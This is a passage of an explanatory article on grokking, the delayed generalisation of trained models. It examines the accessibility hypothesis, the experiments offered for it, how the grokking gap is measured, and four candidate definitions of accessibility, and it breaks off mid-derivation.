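# Accessibility of solution regions as an explanation of grokking, and how to measure it

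## Delayed generalisation and the landscape picture of training

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a model has fitted its training data. The model gets every training example right but keeps failing on examples it has not seen. Then, after hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of further steps with no change to the data or the procedure, it starts getting the unseen examples right too. Power, Burda and colleagues reported the effect in *Grokking* (2021), a workshop paper from OpenAI, and most later work builds on the longer 2022 version. One explanation is that weights that generalise may be hard to reach from where training usually starts, while weights that only memorise are easy to reach. This is a claim about the geometry of training, so this section describes that geometry first.

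### Weights, steps and two kinds of loss

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. The network in the 2022 paper was a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with about 400,000 weights, not counting those that turn input symbols into vectors. The list of these weights, θ, gives the coordinates of a point in a space with about 400,000 dimensions. Training moves this point along a path through the space, normally starting from small random weights.

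The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. The training loss is computed on the examples used for training, and the test loss, or validation loss, on held-out examples. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which is one step if every step uses the whole training set.

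We can picture the training loss as height above weight space and training as a walk downhill. The test loss forms a second landscape over the same space, but the weight updates don't use it, so training can lower the training loss while raising the test loss.

Most grokking experiments add weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, write the update (leaving out a noise term) as

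$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t),$$

where λ is the strength of the decay and ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. At the common setting η = 0.001 and λ = 1, each step takes 0.1% off every weight. A weight on which the gradient had no effect would halve in about 690 steps. An older recipe adds the squared size of the weights to the loss and leaves the shrinking to the gradient. The two recipes are not equivalent under AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, because AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

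### Two toy tasks

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. If p is 5, then 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. The full addition table has 25 entries. A model might train on ten of them, including 3 + 4, and then be tested on 4 + 4, where the answer is 3. The model receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, which don't show that 3 comes just before 4, so it has to learn that structure from the table. Experiments use larger primes. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses p = 97, which makes 9,409 pairs, with 1,882 for training and 7,527 for testing.

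In the hidden parity task, the input is a string of bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among a few relevant bits is odd or even. If the first two bits are relevant and the last two are noise, 01|11 is odd, because its relevant part contains a single one, and 11|01 is even. One experiment in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) hid three relevant bits among 27 random bits. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on parity but about 1% on addition modulo 97, and this difference matters when accuracy thresholds are used.

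Grokking does not always occur on either task, because it depends on the combination of task, data, model and training procedure. Truong, Truong and colleagues trained a small network on inputs of 20, 30 or 40 bits, three of them relevant, and in all 15 runs it generalised no later than it fitted the training set. On modular addition, the delay disappears if the training set contains a large enough share of the addition table.

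### The discovery, and one run in numbers

The best-known curve in Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), the full version of *Grokking*, comes from a network trained on half of the division table modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and got close to perfect only near step one million. Validation loss, which measures error on unseen pairs, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. The team made the case deliberately extreme by leaving out weight decay and extending the run, to show how late generalisation can begin.

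Their other experiments are more useful for explaining the delay. When the network trained on 25–30% of a table of products of permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training examples but never generalised within the step budget, even with 95% of the table for training.

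In the main run of *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo p = 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and every update used all of it, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The network memorised the training pairs during roughly the first 1,400 epochs. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. In between, training and test loss were both flat for thousands of epochs, while the sum of the squared weights kept falling.

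Nanda and colleagues also found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 division run, which grokked without weight decay. Weight decay is therefore often present when networks grok, and necessary in some set-ups, but it cannot be part of the definition.

### Measuring the gap

Let $E_1$ be the epoch or step at which training accuracy first passes a chosen threshold, and $E_2$ the one at which validation accuracy does. The grokking gap is $E_2 - E_1$. Miller and colleagues measured it in their 2023 paper with a threshold of 95% for both. The relative gap, which Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, prefer because it takes out the overall pace of learning, is

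$$\frac{E_2 - E_1}{E_1}.$$

For the addition run, with values of 1,400 and 10,000, these formulas give a gap of 8,600 epochs and a relative gap of about 6. Both results are rough because 1,400 marks the end of a phase rather than a threshold crossing. The division run has a relative gap of the order of 1,000.

The gap and the relative gap can change by quite different amounts. In the modular-addition runs of Truong and colleagues, networks with p = 97 memorised at step 736 on average and generalised at step 1,686, a gap of 950 and a relative gap of 1.3. With p = 53, they memorised at step 250 and generalised at step 2,336, a gap of 2,086 and a relative gap of 8.3. The gap roughly doubled and the relative gap grew more than sixfold, but the time to generalise rose by only about 40%. Most of the increase in the relative gap came from faster memorisation. To judge whether generalising solutions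 have become harder to reach, readers should therefore look at $E_1$ and $E_2$ separately before relying on either measure.

Both measures also depend on the threshold. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues fit the same S-shaped curve to training and validation accuracy, which makes the dependence easy to work out. For a task where guessing scores close to zero, the curve is

$$A(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \mathrm{Erf}\big(s\,(t - t^*)\big)\right],$$

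where Erf is a standard S-shaped function, $t^*$ is the midpoint of the rise and s its steepness. Accuracy reaches a given threshold at time $t^* + c/s$, with c = 0 for a threshold of 50%, 0.91 for 90%, 1.16 for 95% and 1.64 for 99%. Now take an invented run in which training accuracy has its midpoint at step 500 with 1/s = 200, and validation accuracy has its midpoint at step 5,000 with 1/s = 1,000.

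| Threshold (training / validation) | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 500 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 9.0 |
| 95% / 95% | 733 | 6,163 | 5,430 | 7.4 |
| 99% / 99% | 829 | 6,645 | 5,816 | 7.0 |
| 99% / 90% | 829 | 5,906 | 5,077 | 6.1 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% makes the gap longer and the relative gap smaller on the same run. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses the unequal pair in the last row, 99% for training accuracy and 90% for test accuracy. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues use the midpoint between chance and the final accuracy, where the curve is steepest and fits best. For parity that midpoint is 75%, because guessing scores 50%. Comparing gaps across papers therefore requires checking which thresholds they use and whether they measure time in epochs or steps.

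Other quantities are less sensitive to the choice of threshold. Truong, Doan and colleagues recorded the weight norm (the length of the vector of all weights) at the moment of generalisation, and moving the test-accuracy threshold between 80% and 95% changed it by less than 2%. Accuracy rises quickly at the transition, so it crosses these thresholds at nearly the same time, and the norm changes too slowly to differ much between them.

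The loss can also show progress that accuracy does not register. A classifier counts as correct once the right answer has the highest score, by any margin, but its loss stays above zero until it puts all its probability on that answer. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes grokking in accuracy from grokking in loss.

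### Many solutions to the same data

A delay like this is possible only because many different settings of the weights fit the training data. In the division run, the training set held about 4,650 examples, so the network had some 86 weights per example. One equation with two unknowns, such as a + b = 10, has a whole line of solutions. An overparameterised model, which has far more weights than its data can determine, is similar. Its equations are not linear, so comparing the number of weights with the number of examples is only a heuristic, but the weights that fit the data still form a large set, which may or may not be connected, and training could end almost anywhere in it.

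The low-error set contains every setting of the weights whose error on the training data is below some small tolerance. Error here means the part of the loss that measures misfit. Truong and colleagues set the tolerance to zero and distinguish two subsets, memorising solutions with large weights and generalising solutions with small ones. In their p = 97 runs, the squared weight norm averaged about 4,300 when the network had memorised and about 300 after it had generalised.

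Training error cannot tell members of this set apart. Go back to hidden parity with two relevant bits and two noise bits, and train on four strings:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| 01\|11 | odd |
| 11\|00 | even |
| 10\|01 | odd |
| 00\|10 | even |

The true rule has zero training error, but so do the rule "answer odd whenever the last bit is 1" and a lookup table that stores the four training strings and guesses on everything else. On the new string 11|01, the true rule gives even and the last-bit rule gives odd.

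More training data can rule out the last-bit rule. Each additional random string has an even chance of contradicting it, so the chance that it fits twenty more is about one in a million. But the lookup table fits any amount of training data, because it can always store another line, so something other than training error has to favour the true rule over it.

The usual candidate is simplicity. Miller, O'Neill and Bui write the loss as

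$$\text{loss} = \text{error} + \text{complexity},$$

where complexity says how complicated a solution is. The squared size of the weights is the common choice for neural networks, and weight decay pushes in the same direction even where no such term appears in the loss. There is a rough justification for it from information theory: if the weights follow a normal distribution, the length of the shortest program that describes the model is approximately proportional to their average square, plus a constant. Other models call for other measures, such as the depth of a decision tree.

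Miller, O'Neill and Bui explicitly assume that simpler solutions generalise better. This fails for the four strings above, where the last-bit rule is simpler than parity, so a learner that preferred the simplest fit would choose the last-bit rule. The assumption becomes plausible once there is enough data to rule out the simple wrong rules, because the remaining alternatives to the right rule are mainly large lookup tables.

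In the landscape picture, the error hardly changes across the low-error set, so once training reaches that set, the remaining slope comes mostly from the complexity term. That slope can be gentle, which suggests how a long delay before generalisation might arise.

### Three families of explanation

Miller and colleagues sort the explanations of grokking into three families. Landscape explanations concern the shape of the training and test losses over weight space. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to a mismatch between the two losses. Plotted against the weight norm, the training loss is shaped like an L and the test loss like a U. The accessibility hypothesis also belongs to this family and divides weight space into regions by error and complexity. Circuit explanations concern the mechanisms inside the network that compute the answer. Nanda and colleagues describe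 a general mechanism that grows gradually before the memorising parts disappear. The third family, which includes the proposal of Kumar and colleagues, attributes the delay to a shift from a lazy phase of training, in which the network's internal features barely move, to a rich one, in which they change substantially.

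## The accessibility hypothesis and the experiments behind it

Nanda and colleagues give an early form of the accessibility hypothesis in an appendix, under the heading of further speculations. They suggest that some feature of the loss landscape makes the generalising solution "harder to reach", so the network makes little progress until it crosses a threshold and then improves quickly. They describe the evidence as only suggestive. Later in 2023, Miller and colleagues proposed a fuller version in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a revised version of the paper in 2024. Most of their experiments use models other than ordinary neural networks.

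### The argument, premise by premise

Miller and colleagues sort possible solutions by the two parts of the loss, error and complexity. Memorising solutions should lie in the LEHC region, where error is low and complexity is high. Generalising solutions should lie in the LELC region, where both are low. A further region, HELC, has high error and low complexity, and contains solutions that are simple but don't fit the data. The argument has four premises:

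1. Simpler solutions to the task generalise better.
2. The LEHC region is easy to reach from typical starting weights and the LELC region is not, so training quickly finds a solution that fits the data and fails on new examples.
3. A path along which the loss never rises leads from the LEHC region to the LELC region.
4. The complexity penalty slowly moves the model along this path, and validation error falls when the model reaches the LELC region.

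The delay depends on all of these conditions. If the LELC region were as easy to reach as the LEHC region, the model would generalise about as soon as it fitted the training data. If either the path or the penalty were missing, the model would memorise the training data and stay in the LEHC region.

The first premise holds only with enough training data, as the four-string parity example showed. Nanda and colleagues saw what looks like the same effect when they varied the modulus p in their addition task, training on 30% of the table each time. With p = 113, the networks grokked. With p = 53, which leaves about 840 training pairs, they never generalised at the usual weight decay of 1, though they did at 5. With p = 401, or about 48,000 pairs, they generalised straight away at every weight decay the team tried. Nanda and colleagues guess that memorising the few pairs at p = 53 takes only small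 weights, so mild weight decay doesn't favour the general rule.

In the third premise, the loss is the sum of error and complexity, so the error may rise along the path as long as complexity falls by at least as much. A model with error 0.01 and complexity 0.50 could pass through error 0.05 and complexity 0.40 on its way to error 0.01 and complexity 0.10. The premise fits plain gradient descent on a loss that includes the complexity penalty. Under AdamW, weight decay is not part of the loss, so the premise would have to be restated.

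None of the premises involves neurons or layers, so Miller and colleagues infer that grokking should not depend on the type of model and could occur wherever error and complexity together guide the search for a solution.

Miller and colleagues made their proposal more modest between the two versions. In the first abstract, they hypothesised that the accessibility of certain regions governs grokking. They dropped that sentence from the revised abstract, although the premises in the main text still refer to accessible regions. They also renamed their "claim" a "mechanism" and stated that it is not the only route to grokking, since other researchers had meanwhile found grokking without an explicit penalty.

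### Linear regression with two training points

In the simplest experiment, Miller and colleagues trained a model with four weights to classify whether 0.3x is above zero, with x drawn from a normal distribution. They gave the model x and three spurious features, x², x³ and sin(100x), but only two training points. The model learns the target 0.3x by regression, and the sign of its output gives the class. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. The weights started at 0.0005 on x and 0.9 on each spurious feature, so the model's initial output depended almost entirely on the spurious features.

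Across five random seeds, validation accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to about epoch 1,000, and the two were close by about epoch 2,000. Not every run reached 100% validation accuracy. Without the penalty, grokking did not appear even after 1,000,000 epochs.

The model is small enough to show why the penalty matters so much. Two training points cannot determine four weights, and the gradient of the squared error is a weighted sum of the two training inputs,

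$$\nabla_w\,\text{error} \;\propto\; (w\cdot x_1 - y_1)\,x_1 + (w\cdot x_2 - y_2)\,x_2,$$

so it can move the weights only in directions that combine $x_1$ and $x_2$. Any part of the starting weights at right angles to both inputs has no effect on the training error. Without a penalty, this part stays exactly as it was, however long training runs. The penalty shrinks it a little at every step.

Take an invented training pair, x = 1 and x = −1, with the starting weights from the experiment. The solutions are then easy to calculate:

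| Solution | Weights on x, x², x³, sin(100x) | Sum of squared weights | Accuracy on new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached without a penalty | −0.06, 0, 0.84, 0.93 | 1.57 | about 69% |
| Smallest weights that fit | 0.13, 0, 0.13, −0.07 | 0.04 | about 89% |
| True rule | 0.30, 0, 0, 0 | 0.09 | 100% |

Each of these solutions fits both training points exactly. The one in the top row is a memorising solution. Its x³ term makes it accurate for large inputs, but for small inputs its answer mostly follows the sine wave. A weak penalty slowly moves the model from there towards the middle row, and accuracy rises on the way, which illustrates the proposed mechanism on a small scale.

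The example also shows a weakness in the first premise. The simplest fit is not the true rule, because fitting the data with both x and x³ takes smaller weights than fitting it with x alone. So the penalty leads to a better solution but not the best one, which may be why validation accuracy stayed below 100% in some of the real runs.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they needed these unusual starting weights to get a clear demonstration. In the revised version, they varied the starting weights, putting α on x and 1 − α on each spurious feature. The model ended at a similar solution from every start, but the grokking gap shrank as α grew and was about zero at α = 1, where the model starts out using x alone. The task, the penalty and the set of solutions stayed the same throughout, so the change in the delay must come from the starting weights. This is good evidence that the starting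 point matters, but not for the second premise, which is about typical starting weights. Varying α also changes the overall size of the starting weights as well as their split between features, because the sum of their squares goes from 3 at α = 0 to 0.75 at α = 0.75 and back up to 1 at α = 1.

The evidence for grokking in such models no longer depends on a hand-picked run, because *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights.

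### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs covary, and training adjusts its few parameters.

Miller and colleagues used the kernel

$$k(x, x') = \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

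where the amplitude α (unrelated to the α above) sets how far the function strays from zero and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly it can change. If K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, plus the noise variance on its diagonal, training minimises

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^{T}K^{-1}y}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log|K|}_{\text{complexity}}$$

and a constant. The complexity term is large when the kernel allows many different datasets, and it has nothing to do with the size of any weights.

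In the regression experiment, the data were a sine wave, sin(2x), with a little noise. A rough calculation shows how the regions arise. Fix the amplitude at 1 and the noise variance at 0.01, and take many closely spaced training points. The values per point are then approximately:

| Length scale | Error | Complexity | Sum | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far shorter than the spacing of the points | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | LEHC |
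| Far longer than the sine wave | 25.5 | −2.3 | 23.2 | HELC |
| Suited to the sine wave | 0.5 | −2.3 | −1.8 | LELC |

With a very short length scale, the model can pass close to every training point, but its prediction drops to zero in between. With a very long one, it can only fit a flat line. A suitable length scale gives low error and low complexity, and the model predicts well between the points.

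Miller and colleagues trained this model from three kinds of start:

- Start A was in the HELC region, from which the LELC region was easier to reach than the LEHC region.
- Start B was in the LEHC region, from which LELC solutions were harder to reach.
- Start C was already in the LELC region.

Only start B led to grokking. Of the paper's experiments, this one matches the hypothesis most closely. The model has only two adjustable numbers, so the researchers could plot the whole landscape and see the path from each start. The surface they found was more complicated than the one *Omnigrok* had proposed, in which the weights that generalise well lie in a spherical shell called the "Goldilocks zone".

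The kernel formula offers one reason why a start like B may be slow. When the length scale is a quarter of the distance between neighbouring points, the correlation between them is about 0.0003. A small change in length scale then has almost no effect on the loss, so the optimiser has very little slope to follow. In that case, the start would be slow because the route is flat rather than because it is long. The experiment has only one dataset and three kinds of start, so it can illustrate the mechanism but can't show how common such landscapes are.

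Classification is harder to interpret. Class labels don't combine neatly with a normal distribution, so Gaussian-process classification needs approximate inference, as *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) explains. Miller and colleagues used variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution, q, to the one they couldn't calculate. They minimised the error plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior, the distribution the kernel sets before the model sees any labels.

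They observed grokking on two tasks, with five seeds each. In the easier task, the model classified normally distributed numbers as above or below zero. Its final validation accuracy was high but below 100%. The other task was to compute the parity of three relevant bits when the input also had 37 spurious dimensions of normally distributed noise. The model had a separate length scale for each of the 40 dimensions. During training, the length scales grew on the spurious dimensions and shrank on the relevant ones. A long length scale makes the function almost flat in that dimension, so the model was learning which dimensions to ignore. This result is therefore hard to read as grokking without any feature learning.

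In the revised version, Miller and colleagues removed the complexity term on both tasks and concluded that grokking needs it there too. But the term is a doubtful measure of complexity, as they point out. Training changes the kernel as well as q, so the prior in the KL divergence changes too, and values from two epochs are not necessarily comparable. A model could also bring the divergence to zero by setting q equal to the prior, without becoming simple. They found no clear relationship between the term and grokking. These runs support the corollary that Gaussian processes can grok, and the ablation suggests that the term contributes to grokking, but neither shows a model moving from high to low complexity.

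### A Bayesian network from different starting scales

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Its complexity is again a KL divergence, but from a fixed prior, the standard normal distribution, so its values at different epochs are comparable. This divergence is also the length of the message needed to send the model's weights to someone who knows only the prior.

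Miller and colleagues trained such a network on the parity of three relevant bits among 30. They varied the spread of the normal distribution from which they drew the starting means of the weights, with three seeds for each value. This gave starts with different levels of error and complexity. In general, error fell before complexity did, and the runs with longer grokking gaps had spent longer in the LEHC region. According to the revised version, grokking occurred while complexity was falling fastest.

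The events occurred in the order the hypothesis predicts. However, the correlation between the gap and the time in the LEHC region is less informative than it looks. If validation accuracy is low during the gap because complexity is high, the gap is the same thing as time in the LEHC region, and the two would rise together whatever caused the delay. The effect of the starting scale on the gap is more useful evidence, because the researchers set the scale in advance. They note that their starting points may not represent the whole weight space, but argue that practitioners would typically use these values.

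### Concealment

The experiments so far change where training starts, whereas concealment changes the data by adding input dimensions that carry no information about the answer. The model then has to find the relevant dimensions. Miller and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on hidden parity and applied it to six modular tasks: addition, subtraction, division, x² + xy + y², x² + xy + y² + x, and xyx. All six used the prime 7, so each full table has at most 49 entries. The added dimensions contained normally distributed noise in the first version of the paper and random bits in the revised version.

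The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Training ran for up to 1,500 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01. The team added 10, 20, 30 or 40 dimensions and also ran the tasks with none added. The gap grew with the number of added dimensions on every task. They then fitted the curve

$$\text{gap} = e^{\,al + b},$$

where l is the number of added dimensions and a and b are constants. The correlation between l and the logarithm of the gap was 0.92 across all tasks, and between 0.91 and 0.97 on the individual ones.

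This is strong evidence that concealment lengthens the delay, but weak evidence that the growth is exponential. The reported significance test only rejects the possibility that the two quantities are unrelated. A gap that grew quadratically, in proportion to (l + 10)², would still give a correlation of 0.97 on the same logarithmic scale for l = 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Distinguishing quadratic from exponential growth would take a wider range of l or a direct comparison of the fits. Miller and colleagues say only that the trend is likely exponential.

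They explain this by the number of solutions of each kind. The added noise gives each training example something like a serial number, which a model can use to memorise the answers, so more dimensions mean more LEHC solutions. The number of LELC solutions stays relatively low, because the most general solution has to ignore all the added dimensions. The LEHC region therefore becomes more accessible by comparison.

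For parity, we can estimate how many wrong rules fit the training data. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible parity rules, one for each choice of relevant bits. Each random training string rules out about half of the wrong ones, so about 2ⁿ⁻³⁰ remain after 30 strings. That is practically none with three bits and about 1,000 with 40. Each added bit doubles the number, while there is still only one true rule. Most of the surviving rules use around half of the bits, so they are also more complex than the true one. This is a count of rules, but the hypothesis needs a count or volume of weight settings, which could behave differently. Miller and colleagues mention that the volume of a region can shrink exponentially as dimensions are added and suggest a link to their trend, but call the link speculative.

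Concealment also has other effects. Each new input dimension adds 1,000 weights to this network. It also adds noise to every hidden unit's input, which could obscure the early training signal from the relevant inputs. And it can make the training set easier to fit, which lengthens the gap by lowering $E_1$ alone. If an experiment reported only the gap, readers couldn't distinguish these effects.

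The revised version also tests the two manipulations together. If smaller starting weights put the model in a region of lower complexity, they should reduce the effect of concealment. The relative grokking gap still grew with the number of added dimensions but, as predicted, it grew less when the starting weights were smaller. The team had to use the relative gap because networks with smaller starting weights took longer to fit the training data.

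Concealment has since been used to induce grokking deliberately. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller and colleagues applied it to parity to produce runs with a range of gaps, then compared these with an exactly solvable linear model. The relation between the relative gap and the steepness of the transition was similar in both. They concluded that untangling the mechanisms would require further work.

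### The corollary, and what counts as complexity

Later work has supported the corollary on tasks closer to the original ones. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) trained kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. The ones in this paper also learn, over repeated rounds, which features to use in the comparison. They grokked modular arithmetic much as neural networks do. The paper concludes that no general explanation of grokking can depend on the size of a network's weights or on neural circuits.

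This result fits the corollary better than it fits the rest of the hypothesis. The kernel machines' features improved while training and test loss did not. To explain this with the hypothesis, one would have to identify a measure of complexity that fell during that time and explain what caused it to fall.

*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) solves exactly how a linear student model trains on a linear teacher's answers. It finds delayed generalisation with no qualitative change in behaviour at the moment of grokking. A delay in a linear model therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has moved from one kind of solution to another. For the regression with two training points, the evidence for such a move comes from the weights, where the influence of the spurious features slowly faded, and from the run without a penalty.

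Even for neural networks, complexity can mean something other than weight size. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* reports that a small penalty favouring another property, such as few non-zero weights or low-rank weight matrices, also produces grokking when a model with that property generalises on the task. This condition may not hold for few non-zero weights in modular addition. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, none of their modular-addition networks grokked. With dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, all of them grokked at rates of 20% and 50%. They suspect that the general solution to modular addition spreads its computation over many neurons, so a penalty that favours using few of them works against it.

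The first premise, that simpler solutions generalise better, holds only under a suitable measure of simplicity, and the suitable measure differs between tasks. If researchers choose the measure after seeing which solutions generalise, the premise is true by construction, so they have to choose it beforehand for the hypothesis to predict anything.

### Two meanings of accessibility, and a circular argument

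The second premise has a more basic gap, because Miller and colleagues never define accessibility and use it in at least two senses in their experiments. For starts A to C, and in the linear model with varying α, an accessible region is one that is close to the starting point or easy to reach from it. In the explanation of concealment, an accessible region is one that contains many solutions compared with its rival. A region can be accessible in only one of these senses. A single good solution right next to the starting weights is easy to reach but rare, while a huge set of good solutions may be out of reach if training always moves the weights away from it.

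*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) similarly asks whether generalising solutions are rare or are separated from memorising ones by regions that are hard to enter. It cites an analysis of entropy, which measures how many weight settings have a given training loss and test accuracy. Between memorisation and generalisation, the number of available settings did not fall sharply, and the training loss fell steadily. The analysis attributed the delay to slow movement, since gradients are weak once the loss has dropped. If that is right, generalising solutions are neither especially rare nor separated by hard-to-enter regions, and calling them inaccessible would mean only that training takes a long time to reach them.

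The explanation then risks being circular. Suppose a network takes 10,000 epochs to generalise, and the only evidence that the LELC region was hard to reach is that it took 10,000 epochs. The same explanation would fit a delay of any length, so it doesn't explain any particular delay. Some of the paper's interpretations of earlier results have this problem. For example, in networks that learn parity, dense subnetworks that memorise compete with sparse ones that generalise. Miller and colleagues attribute the delay to the lower accessibility of the sparse solutions, but they have no measure of accessibility apart from the delay.

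Researchers can avoid the circular argument by changing or measuring something other than the delay. The experiments with varied starting points do this, because the researchers chose the starting points and then observed the effect on the delay. Concealment does too, though it changes several things at once. None of the experiments estimates how accessible a region is before training and then uses that estimate to predict the length of the delay.

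A more recent experiment shows that such an estimate would have to account for which examples are in the training set. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. With a random half, the network grokked. They then chose the half so that a + b and b + a were always on the same side of the split, keeping the model, settings and training set size the same. Over ten seeds with different splits, validation accuracy stayed low. Grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of such pairs on the same side from 100% towards 70%. In a random split, the share is about 50%.

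Tian and colleagues define a low-loss region, which is similar to the low-error set but applies to any dataset. The definition doesn't depend on the optimiser or on how long training takes, so it avoids the circularity. They conclude that grokking happens only if the low-loss regions of the training and validation data are misaligned and training enters their overlap late.

Their experiment also shows that accessibility depends on the training data as well as on the generalising region. Weights that fit the whole addition table fit both halves of it, however the table is divided, so the set of fully general solutions had the same size and the same distance from the starting weights under both splits. Yet training reached it under only one of them. The number of memorising solutions may well have differed, because the symmetric half contains less information. It includes at least one version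 of only about 50% of the sums of two different numbers, compared with about 75% for a random half. The slopes that training followed also differed. Any measure of accessibility therefore has to specify the training data along with the starting weights and the training procedure.

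## What it could mean to measure accessibility

At least four quantities could measure accessibility, which Miller and colleagues left undefined: the probability that training reaches the region within a given time, the region's volume, the barrier in front of it, and how strongly the early gradient pulls the weights towards it. Each requires a target region G, for example all weights with training error below a small tolerance and test accuracy above 95%. Each also requires a fixed training set, as the symmetric splits of Tian and colleagues showed. The ideas are familiar from probability and optimisation, but work on grokking has no agreed definitions, so the ones below are candidates.

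### Four definitions

The hitting probability is the most direct. Draw starting weights θ₀ from a distribution p₀, train, and let the hitting time $\tau_G$ be the first step at which the weights lie in G, or infinity if that never happens. Then

$$A_T(G) = P(\tau_G \le T),$$

where the probability covers the starting weights and the noise in training, such as the order of the minibatches. This number depends on the landscape, the start, the optimiser and the budget T. If membership of G requires high test accuracy, $\tau_G$ is essentially $E_2$, the time of generalisation, so explaining the delay by a low hitting probability would be circular. The hitting probability is better treated as the outcome that the other three quantities ought to predict.

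Predicting the grokking delay requires a model of how the weights move. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) treats the delay as a hitting time and fits an exponential decay to the period between memorisation and generalisation. The fit is close, with a median R² of 0.97 in the paper's main transformer set-up, but across 13 seeds the fitted constant had a standard deviation of about a third of its mean. The constant can also be fitted only after the delay is over, so a forecast has to use one from earlier runs.

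The volume of G is the chance that random starting weights already lie in it:

$$V(G) = \int_G p_0(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Dividing V, the volume of G, by the volume of the low-error set gives the share of fitting solutions that generalise. If a learner drew new weights independently at every step, its probability of hitting G within T steps would be $1-(1-V)^T$, and the share would be the probability that its first fit generalised. In real training, each step starts from the current weights, so volume need not predict where training goes. Volume depends on the landscape and on p₀ but not on the optimiser, and in principle one can compute it before any training. In practice, G is far too small to hit by plain random draws, so estimating its volume requires more efficient sampling. The local learning coefficient (LLC), a related quantity, describes the volume around a single trained network.

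For the barrier, take a starting point a, usually a memorising solution, and consider every continuous path γ from a to G. Each path has a highest loss. The barrier is the lowest such maximum, less the loss at a:

$$B(a, G) = \inf_{\gamma}\,\max_{0\le s\le 1} L(\gamma(s)) \;-\; L(a).$$

B depends on the landscape and the point a, not on the optimiser. It also depends on whether L is the error alone or includes the complexity penalty. Miller and colleagues' third premise amounts to B = 0 for the loss with the penalty. Nobody can check every path in a large network, so any path a search finds gives only an upper bound on B. The search also needs a generalising solution as its target, which normally comes from a run that has already grokked.

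The early gradient needs a target too. Choose a generalising solution θ* and take the cosine of the angle between the first downhill step and the direction of θ*:

$$C = \frac{-\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_0)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_0)\rVert\;\lVert\theta^*-\theta_0\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that training initially moves straight towards θ*, and 0 means that it moves at right angles to that direction. Another measure, which doesn't require θ*, is how fast the test loss falls at the start. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), that rate is $\nabla L_{\text{test}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{train}}$. Both measures require computing only one or two gradients. Under AdamW, they should use the actual first update instead of the training gradient.

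| Measure | Depends on the start? | Depends on the optimiser? | Available before the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting probability | Yes | Yes | Only through a model of training |
| Volume | Only through p₀ | No | In principle |
| Barrier | Only through the point a | No | If a generalising solution is known |
| Early gradient | Yes | Yes, if it uses the actual update | Yes, given θ* or test labels |

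All four depend on the landscape.

### A model with two weights

An invented model is small enough to work out all four. It computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the right answer is the sign of $x_1$, which is always 1 or −1. During training $x_2$ is 0. At test time $x_2$ is 1 or −1 at random. The training loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(w_1-1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2),$$

and gradient flow from $w_1(0)=0$ gives

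$$w_1(t) = \frac{1-e^{-(1+\lambda)t}}{1+\lambda}, \qquad w_2(t) = w_2(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

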